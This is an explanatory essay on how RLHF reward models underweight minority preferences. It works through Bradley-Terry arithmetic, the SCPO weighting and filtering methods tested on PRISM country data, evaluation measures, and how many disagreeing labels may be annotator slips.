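# Minority preferences in reward models: weighting disagreement or filtering it

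## How a reward model comes to conflict with a minority's preferences

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an answer to a prompt, and the score is meant to predict how much people will like the answer. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for turning a raw text predictor into an assistant. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. First, people compare pairs of answers. Second, the developer fits a reward model to their comparisons. Third, the developer trains the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The third step uses the reward model's scores in place of human judgments, so a preference that the scores do not reflect has no influence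 on the assistant.

### Preference pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one of which an annotator preferred. Developers ask for comparisons because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Annotators usually mark their preference on a graded scale, known as a Likert scale. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Some early projects used eight points, which rules out ties. Before training on these ratings, developers usually reduce each one to which answer won. The winner only has to be better than the other answer, so both may be wrong.

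According to Lambert, professional workforces label the data behind the most popular models, though *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) notes that the judge is often another language model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating the labels as ground truth, because annotators judge under instructions, in a cultural context and under time pressure, and two reasonable people may disagree. Very little of this context reaches the reward model. A training record holds the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, and even when the dataset also identifies the annotator, the standard training formula doesn't use that information.

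### From comparisons to scores

The running example is a pair of answers that *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) took from PRISM, a collection of conversations that people in many countries held with language models and rated. A Canadian participant asked, "Was Nietzsche wrong in his beliefs and writings?" Answer A opens with the long debate over Nietzsche's work, and answer B opens by saying that an AI language model cannot judge a philosophy correct or incorrect. The participant gave B 92 points and A 52, but a reward model with broad training data scored A higher, at 0.51 to B's −0.89.

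To turn two such scores into a prediction, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. With r for the reward, the Bradley-Terry model sets

probability that A beats B = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

The gap here is 0.51 − (−0.89) = 1.40, which gives A a probability of 0.80 and B a probability of 0.20. The prediction depends only on this gap, so adding ten to both rewards would leave it unchanged. This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a reward model a proxy and not an absolute measuring device. The gap is also the log-odds of A, the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's, which is ln(0.80 / 0.20), or about 1.4.

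Training adjusts the rewards to make the annotators' actual choices probable. The quantity that it lowers, the ranking loss, is for each pair

loss = −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer)).

The loss for the Canadian's choice of B is −ln 0.20, or about 1.6. If the same person had chosen A, it would have been −ln 0.80, or about 0.2. Training on either pair raises the preferred answer's reward and lowers the rejected answer's reward. The strength of this adjustment is given by the derivative of the loss, which is one minus the probability that the model already assigns to the preferred answer. It is 0.80 for the choice of B and would be 0.20 for a choice of A, so a pair that contradicts the model here affects the rewards about four times as strongly as a pair that confirms it.

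### Why pooling hides a minority

Suppose now that a large pool of annotators compares A and B, that 80% prefer A and that 20% prefer B. The average loss is lowest where the opposing pushes cancel. That happens when the model gives A a probability of exactly 0.80: the 80% then push with a force of 0.20 each, the 20% push back with 0.80 each, and the totals are equal. The reward gap settles at ln 4, or 1.39. This is almost exactly the gap in the Nietzsche example, so the broad model's two scores are the ones that a pool split four to one would produce. (No such pool need have seen these answers. The model scores new text by extrapolating from other comparisons.)

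Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a single reward model that minimises the ranking loss on pooled data fits the average of the groups' preferences, with each group weighted by its share of the labels. A small group can therefore do little to move that average. Suppose, as an invented example, that Canadians supply a tenth of the labels and 30% of them prefer A, against 86% of everybody else. The pooled share for A is 0.9 × 0.86 + 0.1 × 0.30, or about 80%. If every Canadian switched to B, the pooled share would fall only to about 77%, and A would still be preferred. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the resulting error. The distance between the parameters of the single reward model and those that would fit the group is at least ε(1 − η) / 4D, where η is the group's share of the pool, ε measures how much further the group's preferences lie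 from those of a reference group than any other group's do, and D is an upper bound on the size of the features from which the model computes its scores. The lower bound rises as the group gets smaller or more distinctive.

With two answers, one score per answer can at least reproduce the pooled share, but with three it may not. *MiCRo* (2025) treats the population as a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, one for each subpopulation, because a single reward function systematically underfits such data. For example, suppose 80% of annotators have a reward gap of 3 between A and B and another of 3 between B and a third answer, C, while the remaining 20% have the same gaps in reverse. In the pool, 77% then prefer A to B and 77% prefer B to C. Rewards that match both shares imply that 92% prefer A to C, but the pooled share is only 80%.

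The minority's influence has shrunk by this point, but the gap of 1.39 still reflects the one annotator in five who preferred B. That influence almost disappears in the third step of RLHF. Slocum and colleagues show that under the usual objective, the best policy (the language model that chooses answers) gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model times p^(1/β). Here p is the share of people who prefer that answer, and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, the formula raises the four-to-one odds in favor of A to the tenth power, making them more than a million to one. A starting model that wrote A and B equally often would end up writing A 99.9999% of the time.

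That figure describes the optimum of the objective, and a real training run may stop before reaching it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that stopping early cannot entirely remove the bias, because the training target is itself biased. The paper adds that without any penalty, a 51% to 49% split is enough for the model to give everyone the majority's answer, and that even a reward model that represented human preferences perfectly would not remove the bias. Chakraborty and colleagues found something similar in an experiment with film reviews, in which most of the simulated annotators cared about positive sentiment and a minority cared about brevity. The language model they trained on a single reward wrote very positive text and ignored brevity.

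Slocum and colleagues propose a revised penalty that can bring the assistant's output back into proportion with the population's preferences. This restores variety, but a person who wants B would then get it one time in five, because neither the reward nor the policy depends on who is asking. Serving that person better requires a reward model that represents that person's group.

### The global model and the subgroup

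The broad model in the example is a global reward model, which is trained on broad, pooled preference data and used as the point of comparison. The subgroup is the people whose preferences the developer wants to represent, here the Canadian annotators. A subgroup reward model is a reward model fine-tuned on their preference pairs.

One of the two "global" models that Oh and colleagues use comes from the open-source project OpenAssistant. Its model card, *Reward model trained from human feedback*, lists English as its only language, so "global" should not be read as a survey of world opinion. The model was trained on comparisons of answers to questions, feedback on summaries, and synthetic pairs. On comparisons held back from training, it picked the option that the human had preferred 59% of the time for questions and 67% of the time for summaries. Oh and colleagues accordingly use a global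 model to find where a country's annotators depart from it, without assuming that the model is right.

Two easily confused kinds of quantity describe such a departure. The first kind applies to a single annotator's choice and includes g, the probability that the global model gives to the answer the subgroup annotator preferred. The Canadian preferred B, so g is 0.20. A pair is disagreeing if g is below 0.5 and agreeing if g is above 0.5. When Oh and colleagues used the OpenAssistant model as the global model, about four in ten of the pairs they drew from seven countries were disagreeing.

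P and Q describe the pair of answers and do not depend on which person is judging. P is the global model's probability that A is better, which is 0.80. Q is the share of the subgroup that prefers A. The Nietzsche example records only one Canadian's opinion, so Q is unknown, but suppose it is 0.30. If a hundred Canadians judged the same two answers, they would produce seventy disagreeing pairs with g = 0.20 and thirty agreeing pairs with g = 0.80. If Q were 0.60 instead, most Canadians would side with the global model, but forty of the hundred pairs would still be disagreeing ones, so a single disagreeing pair does not establish that the subgroup and the global model differ.

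### What to do with a disagreeing pair

Besides training on all the subgroup's pairs unchanged, a developer has four main options. Down-weighting makes a disagreeing pair count for less in the training loss, and up-weighting makes it count for more. A disagreement-removing filter drops the disagreeing pairs from the training data, while an agreement-removing filter drops the agreeing pairs and keeps only the disagreeing ones. Oh and colleagues' method, Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization (SCPO), down-weights disagreement, with or without an agreement-removing filter.

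The choice among them depends on what the developer is trying to build. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and Kong, 2024) separates learning several reward models for people who differ from aggregating everyone's preferences into one. For a subgroup reward model, the natural target is Q. If Q is 0.30, the reward for A minus the reward for B should be ln(0.30 / 0.70), or −0.85, so B ranks higher. Plain training on enough Canadian pairs would bring a sufficiently flexible model to that value, by the same balance of pushes that brought the pooled model to 0.80. Weighting the disagreeing pairs differently from the agreeing ones moves the balance away from Q, so a developer needs a reason to do it, such as a shortage of data or a suspicion that many of the disagreeing labels are mistakes.

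When a single model serves everyone, Q is only one input. The developer also has to decide how much weight to give the Canadians' preferences relative to everyone else's, and may keep the pooled average or choose a method that protects the worst-served group. Pooling has already left the Canadians with little influence, and down-weighting their disagreement reduces it further. This differs from discounting doubtful labels in a model built for Canadians.

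Training a separate reward model for each group leaves each model with fewer preference pairs to learn from. Park and colleagues therefore describe the decision as a trade-off between bias, which comes from averaging over people who differ, and variance, which comes from small samples. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026), which describes itself as preliminary, found that separate reward models matched each group of annotators better, but left open whether the gain justifies the extra computation. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues for learning each individual's preferences. She responds to objections about scale, the loss of shared standards and the risk of manipulation by proposing personalisation within fixed safety limits.

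A reward model for each country still pools preferences, only over a smaller population. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that national averages can obscure minorities within a country. Suppose 70% of Canadians prefer B and 30% prefer A. If a developer optimises a language model against a perfectly fitted Canadian reward model, again with β at 0.1 and A and B equally likely at the start, the language model will favour B by nearly 4,800 to one, and the Canadians who prefer A will almost never see it.

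## How the methods are tested: data, models and measures

Oh and colleagues compared three of the four options on the same preference pairs: down-weighting, up-weighting and the agreement-removing filter. They did not test the fourth, a disagreement-removing filter. They also combined down-weighting with the agreement-removing filter, and used the unmodified global model and ordinary fine-tuning on all of a country's pairs as baselines. In this experiment, a treatment that looks best on one measure can look worst on another.

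### The ratings

The pairs come from PRISM, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). Its 1,500 participants, recruited from 75 countries through the crowdwork platform Prolific, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Each was asked to hold six: two on any topic, two on something important to them, and two on something controversial in their community or country. In the first turn, up to four models replied, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation, and in every later turn the participant rated two alternative replies from it.

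The four rated replies in the first turn yield up to six preference pairs, and a later turn yields one. Some pairs are much more informative than others. The two replies in a later turn come from the same model and tend to be similar, and Kirk and colleagues found that their scores are closer together than first-turn scores. Recording only the winner also discards the size of the difference. A Chilean participant who asked why one should not cheat in exams scored the two answers 94 and 93, and a South African who asked how to become financially stable scored two answers 100 and 1, but each comparison becomes one pair. In another pair, a Canadian's preferred answer scored only 17, against 1 for the other. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that scoring on a numerical scale takes more thought than picking a winner and so adds noise to each person's ratings.

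Only the British and American samples match census figures. Elsewhere the researchers set quotas to get similar numbers from each world region, balanced the sexes where they could, and otherwise relied on the English-speaking workers available on Prolific. A "Mexican" reward model in this experiment therefore represents English-speaking Mexican crowdworkers, and Oh and colleagues warn against assuming it would predict preferences expressed in Spanish. The language models were also told to reply in 50 words or fewer, so the data contain little evidence about long explanations or documents.

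### Countries, splits and starting models

Oh and colleagues excluded the United States and the United Kingdom, whose participants they regard as the majority, and kept seven countries with more than 20 participants each: Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. Within each country they assigned 85% of the participants to training and 15% to testing. No person's conversations appear in both sets, so the test measures how well a model predicts new people from the same country. This split leaves few test participants, about three in a country near the minimum of 20.

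Working backwards from the published percentages gives 2,265 test pairs in all, ranging from 122 for Mexico to 462 for Chile. If the 122 Mexican pairs were independent, an accuracy of 60% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. The real margin is probably wider, because each test participant supplied many pairs. The paper's seven-country averages give every country equal weight, so one Mexican pair moves the average nearly four times as much as one Chilean pair.

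Training was run three times, each with a different random seed that changed the order of the training data. The test participants were the same every time, so the spread across runs reflects sensitivity to data order but not to the choice of test participants.

The experiment uses two reward models. One is the OpenAssistant model, which builds on a text encoder called DeBERTa-v3-base. The other is Tülu-3-8B, which is larger and more recent. The unmodified version of each serves as the global model. The researchers fine-tune a copy of it on each country's pairs to produce a subgroup reward model, which they compare with the global model.

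Some of the results are for a "tuned" SCPO, which uses a different cut-off for the filter and a slightly gentler weighting. Oh and colleagues describe a training set and a test set but no third set for choosing these settings. They report their searches over the settings as accuracies on the test pairs, and they adopt the values with the highest average accuracy there. This tends to overstate the tuned version's accuracy by an unknown amount.

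### Overall accuracy and its two parts

Overall accuracy is the share of a country's test pairs on which the model gives the higher reward to the answer that the annotator preferred. Random guessing would score 50%. Accuracy measures how well a subgroup reward model predicts the choices of people in the subgroup, which is its purpose, but no model can reach 100% where those people disagree. If 30% of Canadians prefer answer A about Nietzsche and 70% prefer B, the model's rewards can match the preferences of at most 70% of them.

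Oh and colleagues also report disagreement accuracy, which counts only the pairs that the global model ranks the other way. *Multi-Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, an earlier draft of their paper, warns that a subgroup model might align too closely with the subgroup's more extreme preferences and lose those the subgroup shares with everyone else. They therefore treat high disagreement accuracy as a possible sign of skew, especially when overall accuracy is low.

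The remaining pairs give agreement accuracy, which the paper does not report. The three measures are tied together. If a is the share of test pairs that are agreeing, then

overall accuracy = a × agreement accuracy + (1 − a) × disagreement accuracy.

The global model scores 100% on agreeing pairs and 0% on disagreeing ones because its own rankings determine which set each pair belongs to. Its overall accuracy therefore equals a, the share of agreeing pairs. For the OpenAssistant model in Mexico, a is 51.64%, which corresponds to 63 agreeing and 59 disagreeing pairs out of 122.

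Since fine-tuning starts from the global model, disagreement accuracy is the share of that model's mismatches with the annotators that fine-tuning reversed, and agreement accuracy is the share of its matches that survived. The identity can be used to calculate the unreported agreement accuracy. In Mexico, ordinary fine-tuning reached 60.93% overall and 34.46% on disagreeing pairs, so its accuracy on agreeing pairs must have been 85.7%. Reversed mismatches added 16.7 points to the global model's overall accuracy, and lost matches subtracted 7.4.

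Models that behave very differently can have the same overall accuracy. Suppose 60% of the test pairs are agreeing. The unmodified global model gets all of these right and all the disagreeing pairs wrong, so it scores 60%. A model that gets 80% of the agreeing pairs and 30% of the disagreeing pairs right also scores 60%, as does one that gets 60% of each right. Separate accuracies for agreeing and disagreeing pairs are needed to see that the global model has learned nothing from the subgroup and that the last model no longer agrees with the global model on two fifths of the agreeing pairs.

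Disagreement accuracy can also mislead. A model that reversed all of the global model's rankings would score 100% on it without having learned anything about the country, and in the same example its overall accuracy would be 40%. Adding enough random noise to the global model's rewards would also raise disagreement accuracy, from zero towards 50%. Agreement accuracy has the opposite bias. It starts at 100% and can only fall, so it favours models that change little.

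There is no fixed disagreement accuracy that a good model should reach. In the example of the hundred Canadians who judge the Nietzsche answers, the global model prefers A. If 70 of them prefer B, a perfect Canadian model ranks B first. It gets all 70 disagreeing pairs right and all 30 agreeing pairs wrong, so its disagreement accuracy is 100%. If only 40 prefer B, a perfect model ranks A first and gets all 40 disagreeing pairs wrong, so its disagreement accuracy is 0%. Over a whole test set, the right value depends on how many disagreeing pairs reflect a majority view within the country and how many come from annotation errors or from people whose compatriots would outvote them. Oh and colleagues describe the disagreeing pairs as an operational definition and say that they should not be taken for authentic cultural values.

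Changing the global model also changes which pairs count as disagreeing. Averaged over the seven countries, the Tülu model matches the annotators on 62.6% of pairs and the OpenAssistant model on 58.6%, so Tülu has fewer disagreeing pairs, and they may also be different ones. Disagreement accuracies measured against the two models are therefore not comparable.

### Similarity to survey answers

A second test uses GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice opinion poll questions that Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) assembled in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. The Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys supplied 2,203 of the questions and the World Values Survey supplied 353. The dataset records the share of each country's respondents who chose each option. Oh and colleagues give a reward model the question as a prompt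 and each option as an answer, then compare the scores with a country's shares.

Rewards can be any number, so they first have to be converted into shares that add up to one. The usual conversion is the softmax, which raises e to the power of each reward and divides each result by their total. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) applies the softmax to reward models. *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) also applies it to the predictions of its own method, a separate module that infers a group's preferences from a few examples. This test compares SCPO with that method.

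The comparison itself uses the Jensen-Shannon distance. For two distributions p and q with midpoint m = (p + q) / 2, it is

distance = √( ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m) ), where KL(p‖m) = Σ p log₂(p / m).

The sum runs over the answer options. The distance is symmetric and lies between 0 and 1 (*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, 2020). The reported score is one minus the distance, so identical distributions score 1.

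One survey question asks whether people approve of the United States re-establishing diplomatic relations with Cuba. In Mexico, 54% approved, 24% disapproved, and 22% did not know or refused to answer. Suppose a reward model gives all three options the same reward, so the softmax gives each a probability of one third. The midpoint of the two distributions is then 0.437, 0.287 and 0.277. The two KL terms are 0.031 and 0.032, the square root of their average is 0.18, and the similarity is 0.82. The table repeats the calculation for other invented rewards.

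| Rewards for "approve", "disapprove", "don't know" | Shares after the softmax | Similarity to Mexican answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 58%, 21%, 21% | 0.97 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.82 |
| 0, 0.2, 0 | 31%, 38%, 31% | 0.80 |
| 3, 0, 0 | 91%, 4.5%, 4.5% | 0.64 |

A model that gives every option the same reward scores 0.82 here, and one that gives the wrong answer a slightly higher reward scores 0.80. Both score higher than the model in the last row, which picks the right answer but with large rewards. The first and last rows rank the options identically and differ only in the scale of the rewards. Fine-tuning can change that scale, so similarity can rise without the model's ranking getting closer to a country's order of preference. Zhao and colleagues include a uniform distribution among their baselines, so readers can see what a model with no preference between the options would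 score. Oh and colleagues compare SCPO with the global model and with Zhao's method, but not with a uniform distribution.

Elle found the same sensitivity to the choice of model when comparing seven reward models with PRISM's participants. Similarity to the participants as a whole ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, and scores depended more on the reward model than on the demographic group. The ranking of groups by similarity was more stable across models. Comparing several countries' scores under one fixed model is therefore safer than comparing the absolute scores of two models, but a test of fine-tuning methods has to do the second.

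The Jensen-Shannon distance also ignores the order of the options, so it treats the points on a scale from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly" as unrelated categories. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of language models and Asian public opinion, uses the Wasserstein distance for such questions because it accounts for how far apart two answers are on the scale.

Durmus and colleagues caution that the surveys' designers did not have language models in mind. The populations in this experiment also differ, since the models learn from English-speaking crowdworkers who rated conversations but are compared with survey respondents who answered questions about world affairs. The choice of countries is a more serious problem. Oh and colleagues report survey results only for Chile, Australia, Mexico and Canada. They left out South Africa because GlobalOpinionQA has no data for it, but they dropped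 New Zealand and Israel because ordinary fine-tuning had beaten SCPO there on PRISM. The survey test therefore covers only countries where the method had already done well.

### Differences between countries, and the size of the training set

An average over countries can improve while one country does worse. Kirk and colleagues used PRISM's American sample to demonstrate the general problem. They simulated panels of 100 people, had each panel choose a favourite language model, and checked how well the choice suited the rest of the sample. All-white panels appeared to choose better for the population as a whole than representative panels did, but their choices left non-white participants worse off.

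Worst-group accuracy guards against this by reporting accuracy only for the worst-served group. A second measure is the gap in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups. For the unmodified OpenAssistant model, accuracy is lowest for Mexico, at 51.6%, and highest for South Africa, 12.4 points above that. Oh and colleagues use neither measure, but both can be calculated from their figures for each country.

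These measures are vulnerable to small samples. The lowest of seven noisy figures is likely to be lower than the true minimum, and here it belongs to the country with the fewest test pairs. The gap also narrows when results for the best-served group get worse. Even perfect models may leave a gap, because people in some countries agree with one another more than people in others do, which makes them easier to predict.

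One measure of data efficiency is the share of training data kept. An agreement-removing filter that keeps pairs with g below 0.5 leaves about 41% of the training pairs when the OpenAssistant model sorts them, and about a third when Tülu does. The tuned cut-off leaves 58%. Oh and colleagues report these reductions as a data efficiency of 170% to 280%, roughly the size of the full set divided by the size of the filtered set.

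The share of pairs kept does not measure savings in annotation, because disagreement can be detected only after an annotator has judged a pair, so the developer pays for the discarded judgments too. Training may not get shorter, since the OpenAssistant runs have a limit of 1,024 steps and a smaller set can repeat more often within it. The share kept also does not show whether a benefit comes from the choice of pairs or from the smaller size of the set, so Oh and colleagues also trained on random subsets with the same number of pairs.

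### General ability and cultural knowledge

Fine-tuning on one country's conversations, many of them about controversies and personal values, could damage abilities that those conversations do not require. The standard check is to run a general reward-model benchmark such as RewardBench before and after. These benchmarks contain pairs of answers in which the better one is supposed to be clear, and the best models now get more than 95% of RewardBench right. Elle warns that developers may over-optimise for such benchmarks, so a high score can overstate a model's quality. A sharp fall after fine-tuning would still be informative, but Oh and colleagues do not report scores from before and after. Agreement accuracy is a partial substitute, but it covers only short PRISM conversations.

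Other benchmarks test cultural knowledge directly. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents the largest one for reward models, the Cultural Awareness Reward modeling Benchmark (CARB). Its 8,576 prompts cover ten cultures and four domains: commonsense knowledge, values, safety and language. For each prompt, the reward model has to pick the one suitable answer out of four, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. Strong language models wrote the correct answers using a relevant cultural reference, and a wider range of models wrote the wrong ones using deliberately mismatched references.

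CARB therefore scores a model on whether it recognises what is appropriate in a culture, and assumes that one answer is right, which a preference pair from PRISM does not. CARB also identifies cultures by language, so Chile and Mexico would share the Spanish portion, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand would share the English one. It could not show whether a Chilean model had become more Chilean or only more Latin American.

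A good score may also rest on superficial cues. Zhang and colleagues altered answers and measured how much the rewards changed. Rewards from the best models changed most when the cultural content changed. Rewards from weaker models changed more when the researchers rephrased a sentence, switched its language or removed the name of the culture.

### From the reward model to the assistant

In the Oh experiment, the researchers train reward models but stop before the third step of RLHF, which would use those models to train an assistant, so none of the measures involves an assistant. A trained assistant could differ in several ways from what the test scores suggest.

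Accuracy records only which answer scores higher, so a reward gap of 0.05 counts as much as a gap of 1.40. The size of the gap doesn't matter when a developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, but it does matter under the usual training objective, which penalizes drifting from the starting model. Elle's argument that any two reward models with the same preference rankings will produce the same outcome in training therefore holds in the first case but not the second. With β at 0.1, the gap of 1.40 led to the million-to-one preference described earlier, whereas a gap of 0.05 would lead to a preference of only about 1.6 to one. Weighting changes how strongly each pair affects training, and may alter the gaps even where it doesn't change the ranking.

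Training also pushes an assistant towards high-reward answers, which may be unlike anything in the test set. For example, Kirk and colleagues found that PRISM's participants gave lower scores to replies that refused to engage. A subgroup model that learned to penalise every refusal could do well on the PRISM test pairs, but an assistant trained against it might comply with requests it should refuse. Neither overall accuracy nor survey similarity would reveal this problem.

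Fine-tuning may also preserve or strengthen faults in the starting model. Elle found that the OpenAssistant model tended to prefer stereotyped answers to questions about social groups, on a test that also offered unstereotyped and "unknown" answers. Oh and colleagues did not measure whether their country models do so more or less often, or how the model for one country treats people from another.

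Zhang and colleagues provide the best available evidence on whether reward-model tests predict an assistant's behaviour. They trained the same language model separately with each of 17 reward models. Scores on M-RewardBench, a translated version of RewardBench, explained less than 10% of the variation in how well the resulting assistants handled cultural tasks, and the relationship was not statistically significant. CARB scores explained more than 60%. Those tasks mostly concerned cultural knowledge, which CARB also tests, so the result does not show whether accuracy on a country's preference pairs predicts an assistant's behaviour. No comparable experiment has established whether higher disagreement accuracy leads to an assistant that the subgroup would like better.

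## What a disagreement with the global model can mean

There are three possible explanations for why the Canadian who preferred the non-committal answer about Nietzsche disagreed with the global model. Most Canadians may share the preference. The participant may have chosen by mistake, or followed a passing or purely personal taste. Or the global model may be wrong about people in general, in which case most Americans and Britons would have disagreed with it too. The preference pair looks the same in each case, but only the first is a reason to build a separate Canadian model. Training on a mistaken choice would teach the model something false, and an error in the global model is worth correcting for everyone.

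Oh and colleagues say in their introduction that disagreeing pairs represent distinctive cultural preferences. They later list annotator error as another possibility, and one of their own examples almost certainly reflects an error of the global model rather than a cultural preference. A Canadian asked how to start learning Japanese, and whether they were too old. The preferred answer says that many people find Japanese easier than some other languages. The rejected one begins "I am 58 and have always wanted to learn a new language", which continues the user's message instead of replying to it. The global model gave the reply a reward of −1.5 and the continuation 4.75, so g is about 0.002.

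Other cases are harder to judge. Among the most extreme 5% of responses, Oh and colleagues list an answer about slicing a cheesecake that turns into program code. An annotator apparently preferred it, but may have done so by mistake or may have cared only about the number of slices. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, distinguish annotation errors, which come from carelessness, misread instructions or a faulty interface, from legitimate variation between people. They acknowledge that nobody can yet separate the two reliably, even with the annotators' written explanations.

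### How many disagreements are slips

Labeling errors can be much more common among disagreements with the global model than among labels overall. Suppose a subgroup's real preference differs from the global model's ranking on 20 pairs out of 100, and annotators mark the opposite of their real preference 15% of the time. Of the 20 pairs with a real difference, 17 show up as disagreements and 3 look like agreements. Of the other 80 pairs, 12 show up as disagreements because of labeling errors. So 12 of the 29 disagreements, or about 41%, are errors, which is nearly three times the 15% error rate among all labels.

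With d for the share of pairs on which there is a real difference and f for the share of flipped labels, Bayes' rule gives

share of disagreeing pairs that are errors = (1 − d)f / (d(1 − f) + (1 − d)f).

The table varies the two inputs.

| Pairs with a real difference (d) | Flipped labels (f) | Disagreeing pairs | Errors among disagreeing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 23% | 17% |
| 20% | 15% | 29% | 41% |
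| 20% | 29% | 37% | 62% |
| 10% | 15% | 22% | 61% |
| 40% | 15% | 43% | 21% |

When real differences and flipped labels are equally common, half of the disagreeing pairs are errors. A group that mostly shares the global model's ranking has few real differences, so its disagreements are the most likely to be errors.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives a rough measure of the flip rate. Ten people compared pairs of answers to their own queries, then repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. If each label flips independently with probability f, two labels match with probability (1 − f)² + f², so a 68% match rate corresponds to a flip rate of 20%. The match rate was 74% for preferences first marked "much better" and 59% for those first marked "slightly better", which correspond to flip rates of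 15% and 29%. These flip rates may be somewhat high, because a second rating of "about the same" counted as a change. The sample is also small, so the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance.

The same formula applies to PRISM, where the OpenAssistant model disagrees with about 41% of the labels. If annotators mistakenly flip 15% of all labels, these slips account for roughly a quarter of the disagreements. If they flip 29%, slips account for half. Even with 15% flipped, the annotators' real preferences would still differ from the global model's ranking on 37% of pairs. That 37% includes personal tastes that others in their country don't share and every pair on which the global model is wrong about people in general, so it can't be read as a measure of culture.

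### What annotators disagree about

PRISM has only one rater for each pair, because participants wrote their own prompts. Datasets with several raters per pair give a better view of ordinary disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), who are not the team that built CARB, studied two of them in *Diverging Preferences*. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored the helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The researchers called a pair diverging if annotators favoured different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Annotators strongly preferred opposite answers on 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

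These rates do not rule out labelling mistakes. If four annotators had the same preferences and each mislabelled 15% of pairs, at least two of them would disagree on 48% of pairs. Zhang and colleagues instead base their case on reading the diverging pairs. They identified ten causes from 100 examples per dataset, then three of the researchers labelled 50 new examples from each. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

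| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Limits of the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
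| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes or faulty text in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as complexity, length or an unclear prompt influenced over 75% of disagreements, and that individual tastes explain most disagreements better than annotator error does. The evidence for the second claim is weaker, because none of the ten causes in their taxonomy covers annotator error; the last row refers to mistakes in the answers. If someone clicked the wrong button on a pair with one long and one short answer, the disagreement would probably be counted under length. The taxonomy therefore shows that most disagreements have a plausible explanation other than annotator error, but not how often that explanation is the true one. Xu and colleagues go too far when they cite it as evidence that pure annotation error accounts for fewer than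 a quarter of disagreements.

The taxonomy raises a problem for the cultural interpretation. Oh and colleagues observe that the disagreements their method emphasises often concern tone, style or depth of explanation, and take this as a sign that the method identifies culturally specific ways of communicating. But length, format and complexity also divide annotators in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which don't sort people by country. The Nietzsche pair involves a refusal to take a position, another common source of disagreement. A South African made a similar choice when asking whether rich people control the government, and so did a New Zealander when asking whether schools should teach gender studies. In all three cases, the global model scored the more opinionated answer higher. Three hand-picked examples are weak evidence, but a preference that appears in Canada, South Africa and New Zealand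 may not be specific to any of those countries.

Some disagreements also have little at stake. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 Malaysians whether each of three answers to a prompt was acceptable, with three people judging each of 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers won majority approval. The paper interprets this as evidence of several valid cultural viewpoints, but participants accepted 65% of all answers, and random acceptance at that rate would produce almost the same result. The study does show that people asked to pick one winner may be choosing between answers they find acceptable. In PRISM, the Chilean's one-point preference between two answers about cheating produced a disagreeing pair, with g at 0.33.

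### Reward models and divided opinion

Zhang and colleagues found that a large reward gap often doesn't mean that people broadly agree. They trained reward models on each dataset and compared the gaps for 500 held-out pairs. One model, trained on averaged HelpSteer2 scores, predicted each answer's helpfulness on the five-point scale. Its average gap was 1.57 points on pairs where annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 on pairs where they strongly preferred opposite answers, and 0.86 on pairs that most annotators considered tied. Bradley-Terry models also gave divided pairs similarly large gaps, even when trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority vote.

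With one score per answer, even a gap of zero would be ambiguous. The best gap is zero both when everyone finds answers A and B equally good and when half the population strongly prefers A and the other half strongly prefers B. Xu and colleagues also distinguish tied preferences from disagreement.

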